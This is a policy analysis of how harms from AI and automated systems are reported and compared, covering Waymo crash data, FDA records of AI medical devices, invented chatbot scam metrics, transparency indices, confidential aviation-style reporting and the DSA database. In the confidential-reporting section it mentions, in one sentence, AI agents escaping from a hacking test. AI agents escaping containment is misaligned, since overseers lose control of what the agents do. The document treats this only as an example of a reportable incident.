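Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Austin, Los Angeles, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The reported reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95 per cent, but this figure is based on only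 about three Waymo crashes.

Waymo's figures in the comparison come from its reports to NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and government traffic data, with two adjustments. First, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This is reasonable, but the estimate is national and may not fit these five areas. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent.

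Second, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. This probably matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who took the whole urban area and adjusted for neither factor, put it at 1.27. Their figure for Waymo's own cars is also lower, 0.31 against 0.67, partly because they left out injuries too slight for a police report. The reduction in San Francisco is therefore 90 per cent by Waymo's method and 76 per cent by theirs. For all cities together, the two methods give 82 and 81 per cent, a closer match than such different inputs and periods would normally produce. A safer conclusion is that Waymo's injury crash rate is about a quarter of the human rate or lower.

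Both comparisons leave out freeways. They also favour driverless cars, because these often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. Neither result is evidence about other companies' cars.

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo lists the NHTSA report number of every crash it counts, so anyone can look for omissions. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the figures, including a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer-reviewed. The IIHS study is more independent, although the institute's chief research officer praises Waymo's openness on the company's website, under "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

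All of these studies use Waymo's own mileage figures. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide a human-level injury rate. But a smaller company with a narrower advantage could change its ranking with a modest exaggeration, so a general reporting rule would need some check on mileage.

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark one main record per crash, forbid companies to redact the entire written account, and use the injury scale that police already use. Above all, they want every company to report its miles by month, place and type of operation. A researcher could then download the file and calculate a crash rate the same day.

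### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total at about 1,600. The list had 1,247 entries, 956 of them in radiology, when *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) used it. About 94 per cent of those entries had come through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AI scribes are mostly absent, because the FDA does not generally treat note-taking software as a medical device.

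The list is of limited help to anyone monitoring these products. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, found so little searchable information in it that they built their own search engine. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device, or how often. Evidence from use is especially important because there is little evidence from before release. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could find only three devices evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

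Reports of harm go into a separate database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

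In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to 82 per cent. Even at the lower figure, the reports are concentrated in a few products. Those products may have more users, or makers who report more conscientiously, so the concentration does not show that they are dangerous.

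Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Most of the reports come from so few products that the gap between the two columns may reflect how a couple of companies fill in forms more than it reflects AI. But missing locations are a serious problem for any AI device. A system that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients or scanners, and nobody can find that pattern without knowing which hospital each report came from.

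The categories can also mislead. The sample contains two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in either written report suggests that the monitor was responsible. In another case, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, whose software analyses heart scans, then later had serious chest pain and turned out to have needed treatment. HeartFlow traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this case, but FDA rules include user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, so HeartFlow was probably right to file the report. A better form would have separate fields for what happened to the patient and which part of the process failed.

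Recalls give some idea of what MAUDE misses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and checked them against MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled, which suggests that these sources gave no warning of about half the recalls. The true share may be a little lower, because the researchers matched records by product and company name, which can miss some. Reports are still informative when they exist, since 27 per cent of the devices with a report or notice were recalled, compared with 2.7 per cent of those without.

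*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in devices cleared by July 2023. Only 5.2 per cent had an adverse event report, and 5.8 per cent had a recall. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice when one fails.

### Errors that no single report can show

The FDA designed its reporting rules around hardware such as pumps and hip implants, where a failure is plain from one patient. A fault in a device that makes predictions may show only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient they have an 80 per cent chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be. But if it gives the same 80 per cent to 100 patients and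 only 30 are ill, something is wrong, though no single case would reveal it.

A slow decline in accuracy is just as hard to see. Suppose that software for spotting bleeding in the brain catches 95 per cent of cases when it goes on sale, but only 90 per cent after a hospital changes its scanners. A hospital with 50 such cases a year would expect 2.5 misses a year before the change and 5 after. Even without the decline, it would see five or more misses in about one year out of ten, so the staff would have little reason to suspect a problem. Across 200 hospitals like this one, misses would rise from 500 a year to 1,000. Each miss would look like an error the manufacturer had already disclosed, and possibly nobody would file a report.

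Accuracy can decline for two main reasons. The patients may change, for instance when a hospital takes a tool developed on younger people and starts using it on older ones. Or the link between the signs and the disease may change, for instance when a new treatment alters what a scan looks like in a recovering patient. The FDA's form has no category for either, or for a tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Such a tool harms nobody directly but leaves the hospital without a safeguard it thinks it has.

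Reports also go out of date when the software changes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study which found that 44.9 per cent of authorised radiology AI devices had changed software version.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report every three months on significant changes to the training data and to the conditions of use, and should test whether similar patients get similar results. This would be an improvement, but many manufacturers cannot report what finally happened to a patient unless the hospital tells them.

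### What the FDA has done since 2025

The FDA has recognised the problem but has so far relied on advice and consultation. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the agency's 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Later that year, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how people detect and respond to declining performance in real use and what would trigger a closer look, but said it was not proposing any change of policy.

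RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade association AdvaMed and other industry groups argue that existing quality management rules are sufficient for monitoring these devices. Those rules make companies investigate complaints and correct known faults, but they are much less useful when a device's performance declines without producing complaints.

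On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also urged hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who can switch it off.

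### Why driverless cars are easier to monitor

The wording of the crash order explains only part of the difference. Level 2 systems are subject to the same order, agency and fines as driverless cars, yet their data have many of MAUDE's weaknesses. A robotaxi company runs its own cars, which record every impact, but a company that sells Level 2 cars to the public may depend on an owner to tell it that the system was on. Medical AI manufacturers are in a similar position, because the hospital sees the patient and they do not.

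The choice of trigger also matters. Whether an airbag deployed is a question of fact, and a company can answer it within five days without knowing who was to blame. A device maker has to judge whether its product may have contributed to an injury, which can be very difficult when the product made a wrong prediction. Crashes also leave evidence with other people, such as police officers, injured pedestrians and passers-by with phones. A tumour that AI missed looks much like one that a doctor missed, and the patient may never find out that software was involved.

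Neither system requires companies to report how much people use their products. Waymo's crash rate is known because the company chose to publish the miles its cars have driven. It has good commercial reasons to keep doing so while the figures are favourable, but a company with a poor record would have good reason to withhold them. Calculating a comparable rate for a scan-reading device would require the number of scans it has read, by hospital and software version, and the number of times it disagreed with the final diagnosis.

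Hospitals would have to do much of the work of comparing results with diagnoses, but not all of them would need to take part. In the brain scan example, ten hospitals that checked every patient would expect 25 misses in a year before the decline and 50 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A network like the one ECRI is trying to build could be enough to find such a problem, if its members use the same device and record diagnoses in the same way.

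## Writing a report that others can compare, and deciding who may read it

The figures in AI companies' periodic reports are comparable only if the companies all count the same thing. A shared format would solve much of this problem, but it would also make companies reveal more, so it is hard to design a report without also deciding who may read it.

### Three figures for the same harm

Imagine three chatbot companies whose users sometimes ask for help writing scam messages. Company A announces that its filter blocked 120,000 such requests between April and June. Company B says 0.02 per cent of its conversations in those months involved scams. Company C says it confirmed 900 cases over the whole year. (All these numbers are invented.) A reader who had only these figures would probably conclude that A had the biggest problem and C the smallest.

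None of these figures measures the harm. A's figure counts scams that the filter prevented, so a better filter would raise it. B's figure includes people who pasted in a suspicious email to ask whether it was genuine. C's figure covers only cases that somebody complained about and an employee investigated, so C could lower its figure by employing fewer investigators.

Dividing by usage does not help much. A handled 2 billion conversations in the quarter, B 100 million and C 50 million. That gives 60 blocked requests per million conversations for A and 200 flagged conversations per million for B. If 300 of C's cases fell in the quarter, C has 6 confirmed cases per million and still looks safest by a wide margin.

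To rank the companies, somebody has to choose one definition, such as "a conversation in which the chatbot wrote a message that a scammer could send", and have the same reviewers apply it to all three. These conversations are so rare that a random sample of 100,000 might contain about six from C and none from A, so the reviewers would first run a broad automated screen and then check samples of both the conversations it flagged and those it didn't. The table shows what they might find.

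| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 120,000 blocked requests | 0.02% of conversations | 900 confirmed cases |
| Period | April to June | April to June | Whole year |
| Conversations, April to June | 2 billion | 100 million | 50 million |
| What the reviewers found | 10% of blocks were mistakes; the filter stopped 90% of genuine requests; each conversation in which it failed had 1.5 scam messages on average | Half the flagged conversations were innocent; the chatbot refused in 80% of the rest | 300 cases fell in the quarter; investigators had confirmed one case in ten |
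| Conversations that produced a scam message | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Rate per million conversations | 4 | 20 | 60 |

For A, 108,000 of the blocked requests were genuine. That was 90 per cent of all genuine requests, so there were 120,000 genuine requests in total, and 12,000 of them got through, in 8,000 conversations.

This reverses the ranking that the headlines suggested, but the new ranking needs a margin of error. If C's investigators might have confirmed between 5 and 20 per cent of cases, C's rate is between 30 and 120 per million, which is still worse than B's. If they might have confirmed as many as 40 per cent, C's rate could be as low as 15, and nobody could be sure whether B or C was worse.

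The best denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. A police force worried about the total number of scams would start with A, which produced the most. A buyer comparing safeguards would want to divide by the number of attempts, since C's rate may be high partly because scammers prefer it.

### What each entry has to contain

A usable definition settles borderline cases in advance. Without a rule, one company will count a misleading sales email as a scam and another will not. The unit of counting also matters, because a user who rephrases a request ten times has made ten requests in one conversation.

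The reporting period needs a start date, an end date and a rule for which event determines a case's date. If C's investigators take four months to confirm a case, a scam from May will appear in the autumn figures unless C uses the date of the conversation. The report also needs to identify the product and the model version. If A replaced its model in the middle of May, its quarterly figure is an average of two systems, and the newer one could be much worse than that average.

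The report should be a file that a program can read, with one figure per row and the same column names for every company. If companies used PDFs instead, somebody would have to copy the figures out, and fifty companies reporting 20 figures every quarter would produce 4,000 a year.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow useful terms from corporate sustainability reporting, where both have worked for decades. They use comparability to mean standard topics and formats, which let readers follow a company over time and compare it with others. Consistency means that a company keeps its methods, boundaries and categories the same from year to year. Timeliness means reporting on a regular schedule, so that the information is available when someone has to make a decision.

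Keeping definitions consistent can get in the way of improving them. If B adopts the better definition of a scam conversation, its published rate will fall from 200 to 20 per million, and a careless reader will think B has become ten times safer. The usual remedy is to publish the rate under both definitions for at least one reporting period.

### The formats already in use

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. A system card covers the model together with its filters and other safeguards, and for a leading model it can exceed 100 pages. Companies write both kinds of card for a product's release, so the cards mostly describe tests and contain little or nothing about what happened to users afterwards.

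Companies' reports on their AI models are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclose about their main models. Twelve published capability results, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model. Two provided the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

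The Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative from 2023, includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the initiative's reporting framework, which is a questionnaire, and publishes the answers. The first version, launched in 2025, asked about subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management, and companies answered mostly in prose. The framework is now at version 2.0. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of OECD articles on the new submissions, and *Governing agentic AI*, a later article in the series, covers how companies oversee AI agents.

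The OECD's stated aim is "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". That is worthwhile, but comparing measures doesn't show how well they work. A, B and C could all truthfully answer that they look for fraud and investigate it, without telling a reader how often each chatbot writes a scam. The questionnaire is more useful for finding companies that have no process at all. It may also save work for companies that have to report elsewhere, and *Bridging frameworks* looks at where version 2.0 overlaps with the EU's rules.

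*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a July draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. It recommends what any company that develops or uses AI, including banks and hospital groups, should put in its financial, sustainability and other public reports. Its four headings are governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. Some of its questions would produce valuable answers, such as what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses, or how serious a problem must be before it goes to the board.

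The draft says that it does not create a new standard. Under metrics, it lists items such as "safety of AI systems and AI incident reports" without defining them or giving units or denominators. Companies A, B and C could therefore comply fully using the figures they already publish. Partnership on AI anticipates this objection, saying that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many effects are hard to quantify. This is a fair defence for effects such as job quality, but a weaker one for blocked requests and confirmed cases, which companies already count.

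Another difficulty is that the draft relies on materiality, the accounting principle that a report should include everything that could influence its readers' decisions and nothing else. Investors in a company with billions in revenue may not care about 3,000 scam messages, although the victims do. European sustainability standards address this by requiring companies to consider effects on people as well as on their own finances, while the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards cover only the finances. Under either set of standards, the company makes the first judgement about what is material.

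Different readers also need different documents. Partnership on AI rates eight types of report by how much six audiences use them. It considers model and system cards of primary use to regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but less central for investors and civil society groups. It rates incident reports similarly, but expects investors and civil society groups to use them even less. That may describe present habits, but civil society groups have good reason to want incident data in a readable form.

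Some companies also publish case studies. Allison-Hope and Wallace praise Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Both have a stake in the draft, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it. One case in the report is a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A government can learn far more about what to look for from cases like this than from a percentage. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so they cannot show whether misuse is growing or whether a rival has more of it.

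### Common fields with a profile for each sector

A single reporting format for every kind of AI would either be too vague for hospitals or include many questions that don't apply to banks. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a possible solution from NIST, following a meeting between the agency and a committee of companies. A universal template sets the shared fields and their definitions, and a "profile" for each sector specifies how those fields apply there. The table is an invented illustration.

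| Field | Common rule | Profile for medical scribes | Profile for bank chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | One completed task | One consultation | One customer conversation |
| Harmful error | An output that could harm someone who relied on it | A wrong drug, dose or allergy | A wrong fee, balance or repayment date |
| Method of checking | Trained people check a random sample | Clinicians compare notes with recordings | Staff compare answers with account records |
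| Groups to report separately | Those at higher risk of errors | Patients by language and accent | Customers by age and disability |

With these rules, a hospital could compare two AI scribes directly. Comparisons between sectors would still be rough, because three errors in 1,000 consultations may do much more damage than three in 1,000 questions about bank fees. A regulator could at least tell which sectors were reporting and whether their error rates were rising.

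Partnership on AI sees an advantage in using profiles to spread the work of standard-setting among many groups. People who know a sector would write better definitions, but they may also have an interest in flattering ones. A group of scribe vendors might, for example, count a wrong dose as an error only if the doctor signed the note without correcting it, which would hide most of the software's mistakes. It would be safer to let profiles add detail to a common field but never change or remove the field itself.

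General-purpose chatbots do not fit neatly into this scheme, because one product may give medical, financial and legal advice. Its developer would have to sort conversations by subject and complete several profiles. The committee also suggested plain language, mock templates that show what a good entry looks like, and trials outside the technology industry. The trials seem especially important, because a small clinic may be unable to fill in a form that a software company finds easy.

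### What the Transparency Index measures

The best-known attempt to compare companies' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build products on.) The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on topics ranging from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers.

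For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and they compiled reports for six others from public information, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part.

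| Edition | Companies scored | Reports written by the companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

In the latest edition, from 2025, scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and safety staff may insist on more information than an ordinary user would.

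The Index's score fell from 58 to 41 between two editions that lack the consistency readers need from a periodic report. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. Wan and colleagues nevertheless treat the fall as a loss of the progress made in 2024.

The group of companies changed too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. The share of contacted companies that took part also dropped, from 74 to 30 per cent. This probably lowered scores, because the companies that took part in 2024 each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

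Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But nobody can tell from the averages how large the real decline was. The researchers could find out by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

### How little companies disclose about use

The 13 companies earned an average of 25 per cent of the available points for usage data, and six of them earned none. They averaged 29 per cent for impact, which covers matters such as who uses the model and in which products. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, the denominator that outsiders most need.

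Writer nevertheless scored 100 per cent on usage data, probably because of a rule that lets a developer earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. Writer and IBM both disclosed that their business customers do not tell them enough about how they use the models. The rule is reasonable because it rewards candour and directs researchers to the right company, but it also means that a developer can get a perfect score on usage while the public knows very little about how its models are used.

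The average for post-deployment monitoring was 43 per cent. IBM scored 100, Writer 86, and OpenAI and AI21 Labs 71, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The seven indicators in this group concern arrangements:

- rewards for people who find flaws
- a procedure for reporting flaws
- a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers
- reporting of security incidents
- reporting of misuse
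- coordination with governments
- a way for users to give feedback

A company can have all seven and still run a dangerous product. It could also gain points by publishing a very poor safety record. The Index is good evidence of what companies are willing to reveal, but it is not a safety ranking.

Partnership on AI published a similar review, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Its staff assessed 13 organisations, only nine of which are also in the Index, on four practices divided into 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The report draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and grades progress between 2025 and 2026.

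The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information, which in Partnership on AI's earlier definition can include usage by country and data on users' inputs and the outputs they receive. They had made moderate progress on the other three practices: researching effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. Other companies had made only limited progress on incidents. The summary rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, which shows that such grades can be inconsistent without a numerical rule.

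The progress found in this review is consistent with the fall in the Index, because the two cover different periods and companies, and a company can improve a great deal and still disclose little. Both support Partnership on AI's conclusion that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

Child sexual abuse material is the one type of misuse that companies do report, probably because US law requires online companies to report it to a national clearing house when they become aware of it. Companies also publish environmental figures, but they calculate them in different ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

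### Public, vetted researchers or regulator only

Companies have reasons not to publish everything. Publication can expose users' private information or commercial secrets, and describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. These reasons apply to particular facts, but companies sometimes use them to withhold whole subjects.

The Index provides a small test of the security argument. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little, if at all. They are probably right, because knowing that a company restricts access to its servers would not help a thief much.

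Some objections also weaken over time. A flaw is safe to describe once the company has repaired it, and last year's sales by sector are much less sensitive than last month's. A reporting rule could let a company withhold such items for a fixed period, after which they become public unless a regulator grants an extension. The following division would meet most of the objections.

| Information | First readers | What the public gets |
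|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm, with definition, period and margin of error | Everyone | The full entry |
| Exact amount of use by product | Regulator | A range at once, the exact figure after a year |
| Samples of conversations | Vetted researchers, on a secure system | The researchers' results and method |
| An unrepaired flaw | Regulator and the companies affected | A description after the repair |

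In this scheme, vetted researchers read conversations from A, B and C to calculate the three comparable rates. The EU already has a procedure for vetting researchers who study large online platforms. Other vetted teams should be able to use the same sample so that they can check the first team's work.

Giving reports only to a regulator is simpler, and companies may be franker in private. Partnership on AI finds that private as well as public reporting of security incidents speeds up the detection of threats. But it worries that private reporting is becoming the norm. It argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors", and that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust.

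The public seems to be getting more documents about policies and aggregate use, while reports about specific failures go to officials. California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks but exempts incident reports from its public records law. The leading companies now volunteer more about usage than they did. The EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from developers of general-purpose models beyond a summary of their training data, according to Wan and colleagues, and the code of practice that accompanies it only encourages them to consider publishing more.

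That is a poor division, because outsiders have done useful work with reports of specific failures, such as the crash reports used in the insurance institute's study of Waymo. If those reports had been available only to the road safety agency, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's own analysis or wait for the agency to find the staff to do one.

### Publishing usage without publishing conversations

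Companies can publish much of what outsiders need about usage without showing anyone a conversation. Anthropic has gone furthest with this, in Wan and colleagues' view, by analysing a million consumer conversations and publishing the results. The usual method has four steps:

1. An AI model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions, for example under "help with a CV".
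3. The company discards any group with too few users, since a group of two people in a small town could identify them.
4. It publishes each remaining group's share of the total.

Doing this puts any one user at far less risk than letting researchers read the original conversations. Some risk remains, because the company's software still processes every conversation and a description may retain a revealing detail. Partnership on AI's conclusion that companies that host their own services can do this without compromising privacy is therefore a little too strong.

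The third step can hide dangerous uses from monitors, because these uses are often rare. If Company C drops every group with fewer than 1,000 users, and 600 users produced its 3,000 scam conversations, the report will leave out scams.

Another way to protect users is to keep small groups and add random noise to the counts. Differential privacy, the mathematical version of this idea, ensures that the published figures would look almost the same whether or not the company had included any one person. If each user can change a count by at most one, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose width is:

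scale = 1 / ε

A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. With ε at 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2, and the published count is within about 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time (2 × ln 20). That would hardly change C's count of 600 users, but it would make a count of 8 almost meaningless. The method can therefore keep scams in the report, but it can't help with harms that affect only a handful of people. Each further figure about the same users also weakens their privacy protection, so a company has to decide in advance how many to publish.

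Aggregate reports have other limits. The company chooses the categories, and its classifier's mistakes can outnumber the true cases in a small group. For very rare harms, incident reports and witnesses are better sources.

### Confidential reports on the aviation model

Employees often know about failures that their company has not reported. NASA's confidential scheme for US aviation, which is open to air traffic controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, collects such accounts like this:

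1. The pilot describes the event and puts their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the account, telephone the pilot if something is unclear, and warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards.
3. They return the strip to the pilot, remove details that could identify anyone, and add the account to a public database.
4. If the regulator learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot can use the strip to prove that they reported it within ten days.

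The strip does not protect a pilot who has had another violation in the past five years, and it does not cover accidents or crimes. Unusually, the public can read a candid account without learning who wrote it.

A reporting scheme for AI could let an engineer report that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week. It would need a trusted host outside both the industry and the regulator, and legal protection for people who report if their employer enforces a confidentiality agreement. The hardest part would be hiding the source. Thousands of flights take off in the US every day, so an account of a missed instruction while approaching an airport could have come from almost anyone. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and an account of 700 agents escaping from a hacking test would identify OpenAI. The host could combine several similar cases or wait a year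 before publishing, but some reports would have to remain private.

Confidential reports would not provide rates either. A rise in the number sent to NASA may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust the scheme, and the reports alone cannot show which.

Aviation can keep its near-miss reports confidential partly because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings, with the airline's name. AI has no equivalent body. If governments adopted confidential reporting for AI without also requiring public investigations of serious accidents, even less information about specific failures would reach the public.

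## Keeping reports current in a shared database

Companies that agree on what to count must still decide when to update their reports. A report describes one version of an AI system under one set of conditions, and both can change within weeks. One remedy is a shared database that companies update continuously. The largest trial of this is the DSA Transparency Database, which collects online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content in the EU.

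### Why a report goes out of date

Suppose the maker of an AI scribe reports in March that three in every 1,000 notes contain a wrong drug, dose or allergy. In April it switches to a newer model. In May it adds an instruction to keep notes short, and the scribe starts leaving out allergies. In June it connects the scribe to the hospital's prescribing system, so a wrong dose now goes straight into a draft prescription. The first two changes may make the published error rate wrong. The third could make each error more dangerous even if the rate stays the same.

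Changes to a system's instructions are easy to overlook because the model stays the same, so even a careful report on the underlying model would not reveal them. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said it would publish Grok's prompts from then on.

Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes by repeating tests, but measuring how a change affected the error rate takes much longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the scribe's rate had doubled, from 3 to 6 per 1,000, clinicians would need to check about 7,800 notes from each version. At 200 notes a day, each version would take 39 days. If the maker updated the scribe every month, clinicians would never finish checking one version before the next arrived.

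### By calendar, by change or by continuous feed

A fixed schedule, such as one report a year, is easy to enforce because anyone can see when a report is late. But an annual report on a product that changes every six weeks describes the current version for at most six weeks of the year.

Under a material-change rule, the company updates its report whenever something important changes. This follows the product more closely, but the company usually decides what is important. Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each raise the number of errors by 5 per cent, the number rises by 63 per cent, although no single update would cross a threshold of 10 per cent. Comparing each version with the one in the last report, instead of with the previous version, would solve this problem.

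With a continuous feed, the company's software sends a record whenever a specified event happens, or at short fixed intervals. Nobody has to decide when to report, but the feed can include only what the company already records or can work out quickly.

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both combine the first two rules. Developers can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

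| Update rule | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Large developers review their safety framework every year. They send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. | Developers reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months. They update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. |
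| Material change | Developers publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers publish a materially changed framework within 30 days and explain the change. | Developers update a model's safety report if they have reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example after giving the model new tools or after a serious incident. |
| Continuous feed | None | None |

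SB 53 gives no threshold for a substantial modification, so developers have considerable freedom to decide what counts as one. The EU code is more specific, but the full safety reports go to the AI Office and the public sees a summary at most. Both sets of rules apply to model developers, so a company that rewrote its AI scribe's instructions would usually not have to report anything under either.

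### One statement of reasons, field by field

When an online platform removes or restricts a user's content, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons and to send a copy, without personal data, to the public database. The largest platforms began filing in September 2023, and others had to join from February 2024. The table is based on a sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms.

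| Field | Entry in the sample | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Access to the content disabled, payments ended, service and account suspended | At least one of four kinds |
| Type of account | Business | Optional |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms | Required; the alternative is "illegal content" |
| Rule broken, and why the content breaks it | Placeholder text | Required; up to 500 and 2,000 characters |
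| Also illegal? | Yes | Optional |
| Type of content | Video, audio and synthetic media | Required |
| Category | Cyber violence against women | Required; one of 16 |
| Facts behind the decision | Placeholder text | Required; up to 5,000 characters |
| Who raised the problem | A trusted flagger, meaning a body officially approved to report illegal content | Required |
| Automated detection | No | Required; yes or no |
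| Automated decision | Partially | Required; fully, partially or not |
| Countries affected | Portugal, Spain and Germany | Required |
| Language of the content | English | Optional |
| Dates of the content and the restriction | 8 August 2023 for both | Required |
| End of the restriction | 8 August 2023, for payments only | Blank if indefinite |
| Platform's own reference | TK421 | Required; unique within the platform |

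Platforms can add further categories and keywords, such as "phishing" or "hate speech". They file through a web form or an API that accepts up to 100 statements at a time. If one statement in a batch has an invalid entry, the system rejects the whole batch. It would reject "maybe" as an answer to whether a decision was automated, but it would accept a false "no".

### Volume, speed and access

In one recent six-month period, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements, or about 21 million a day, according to the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Platforms described 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated.

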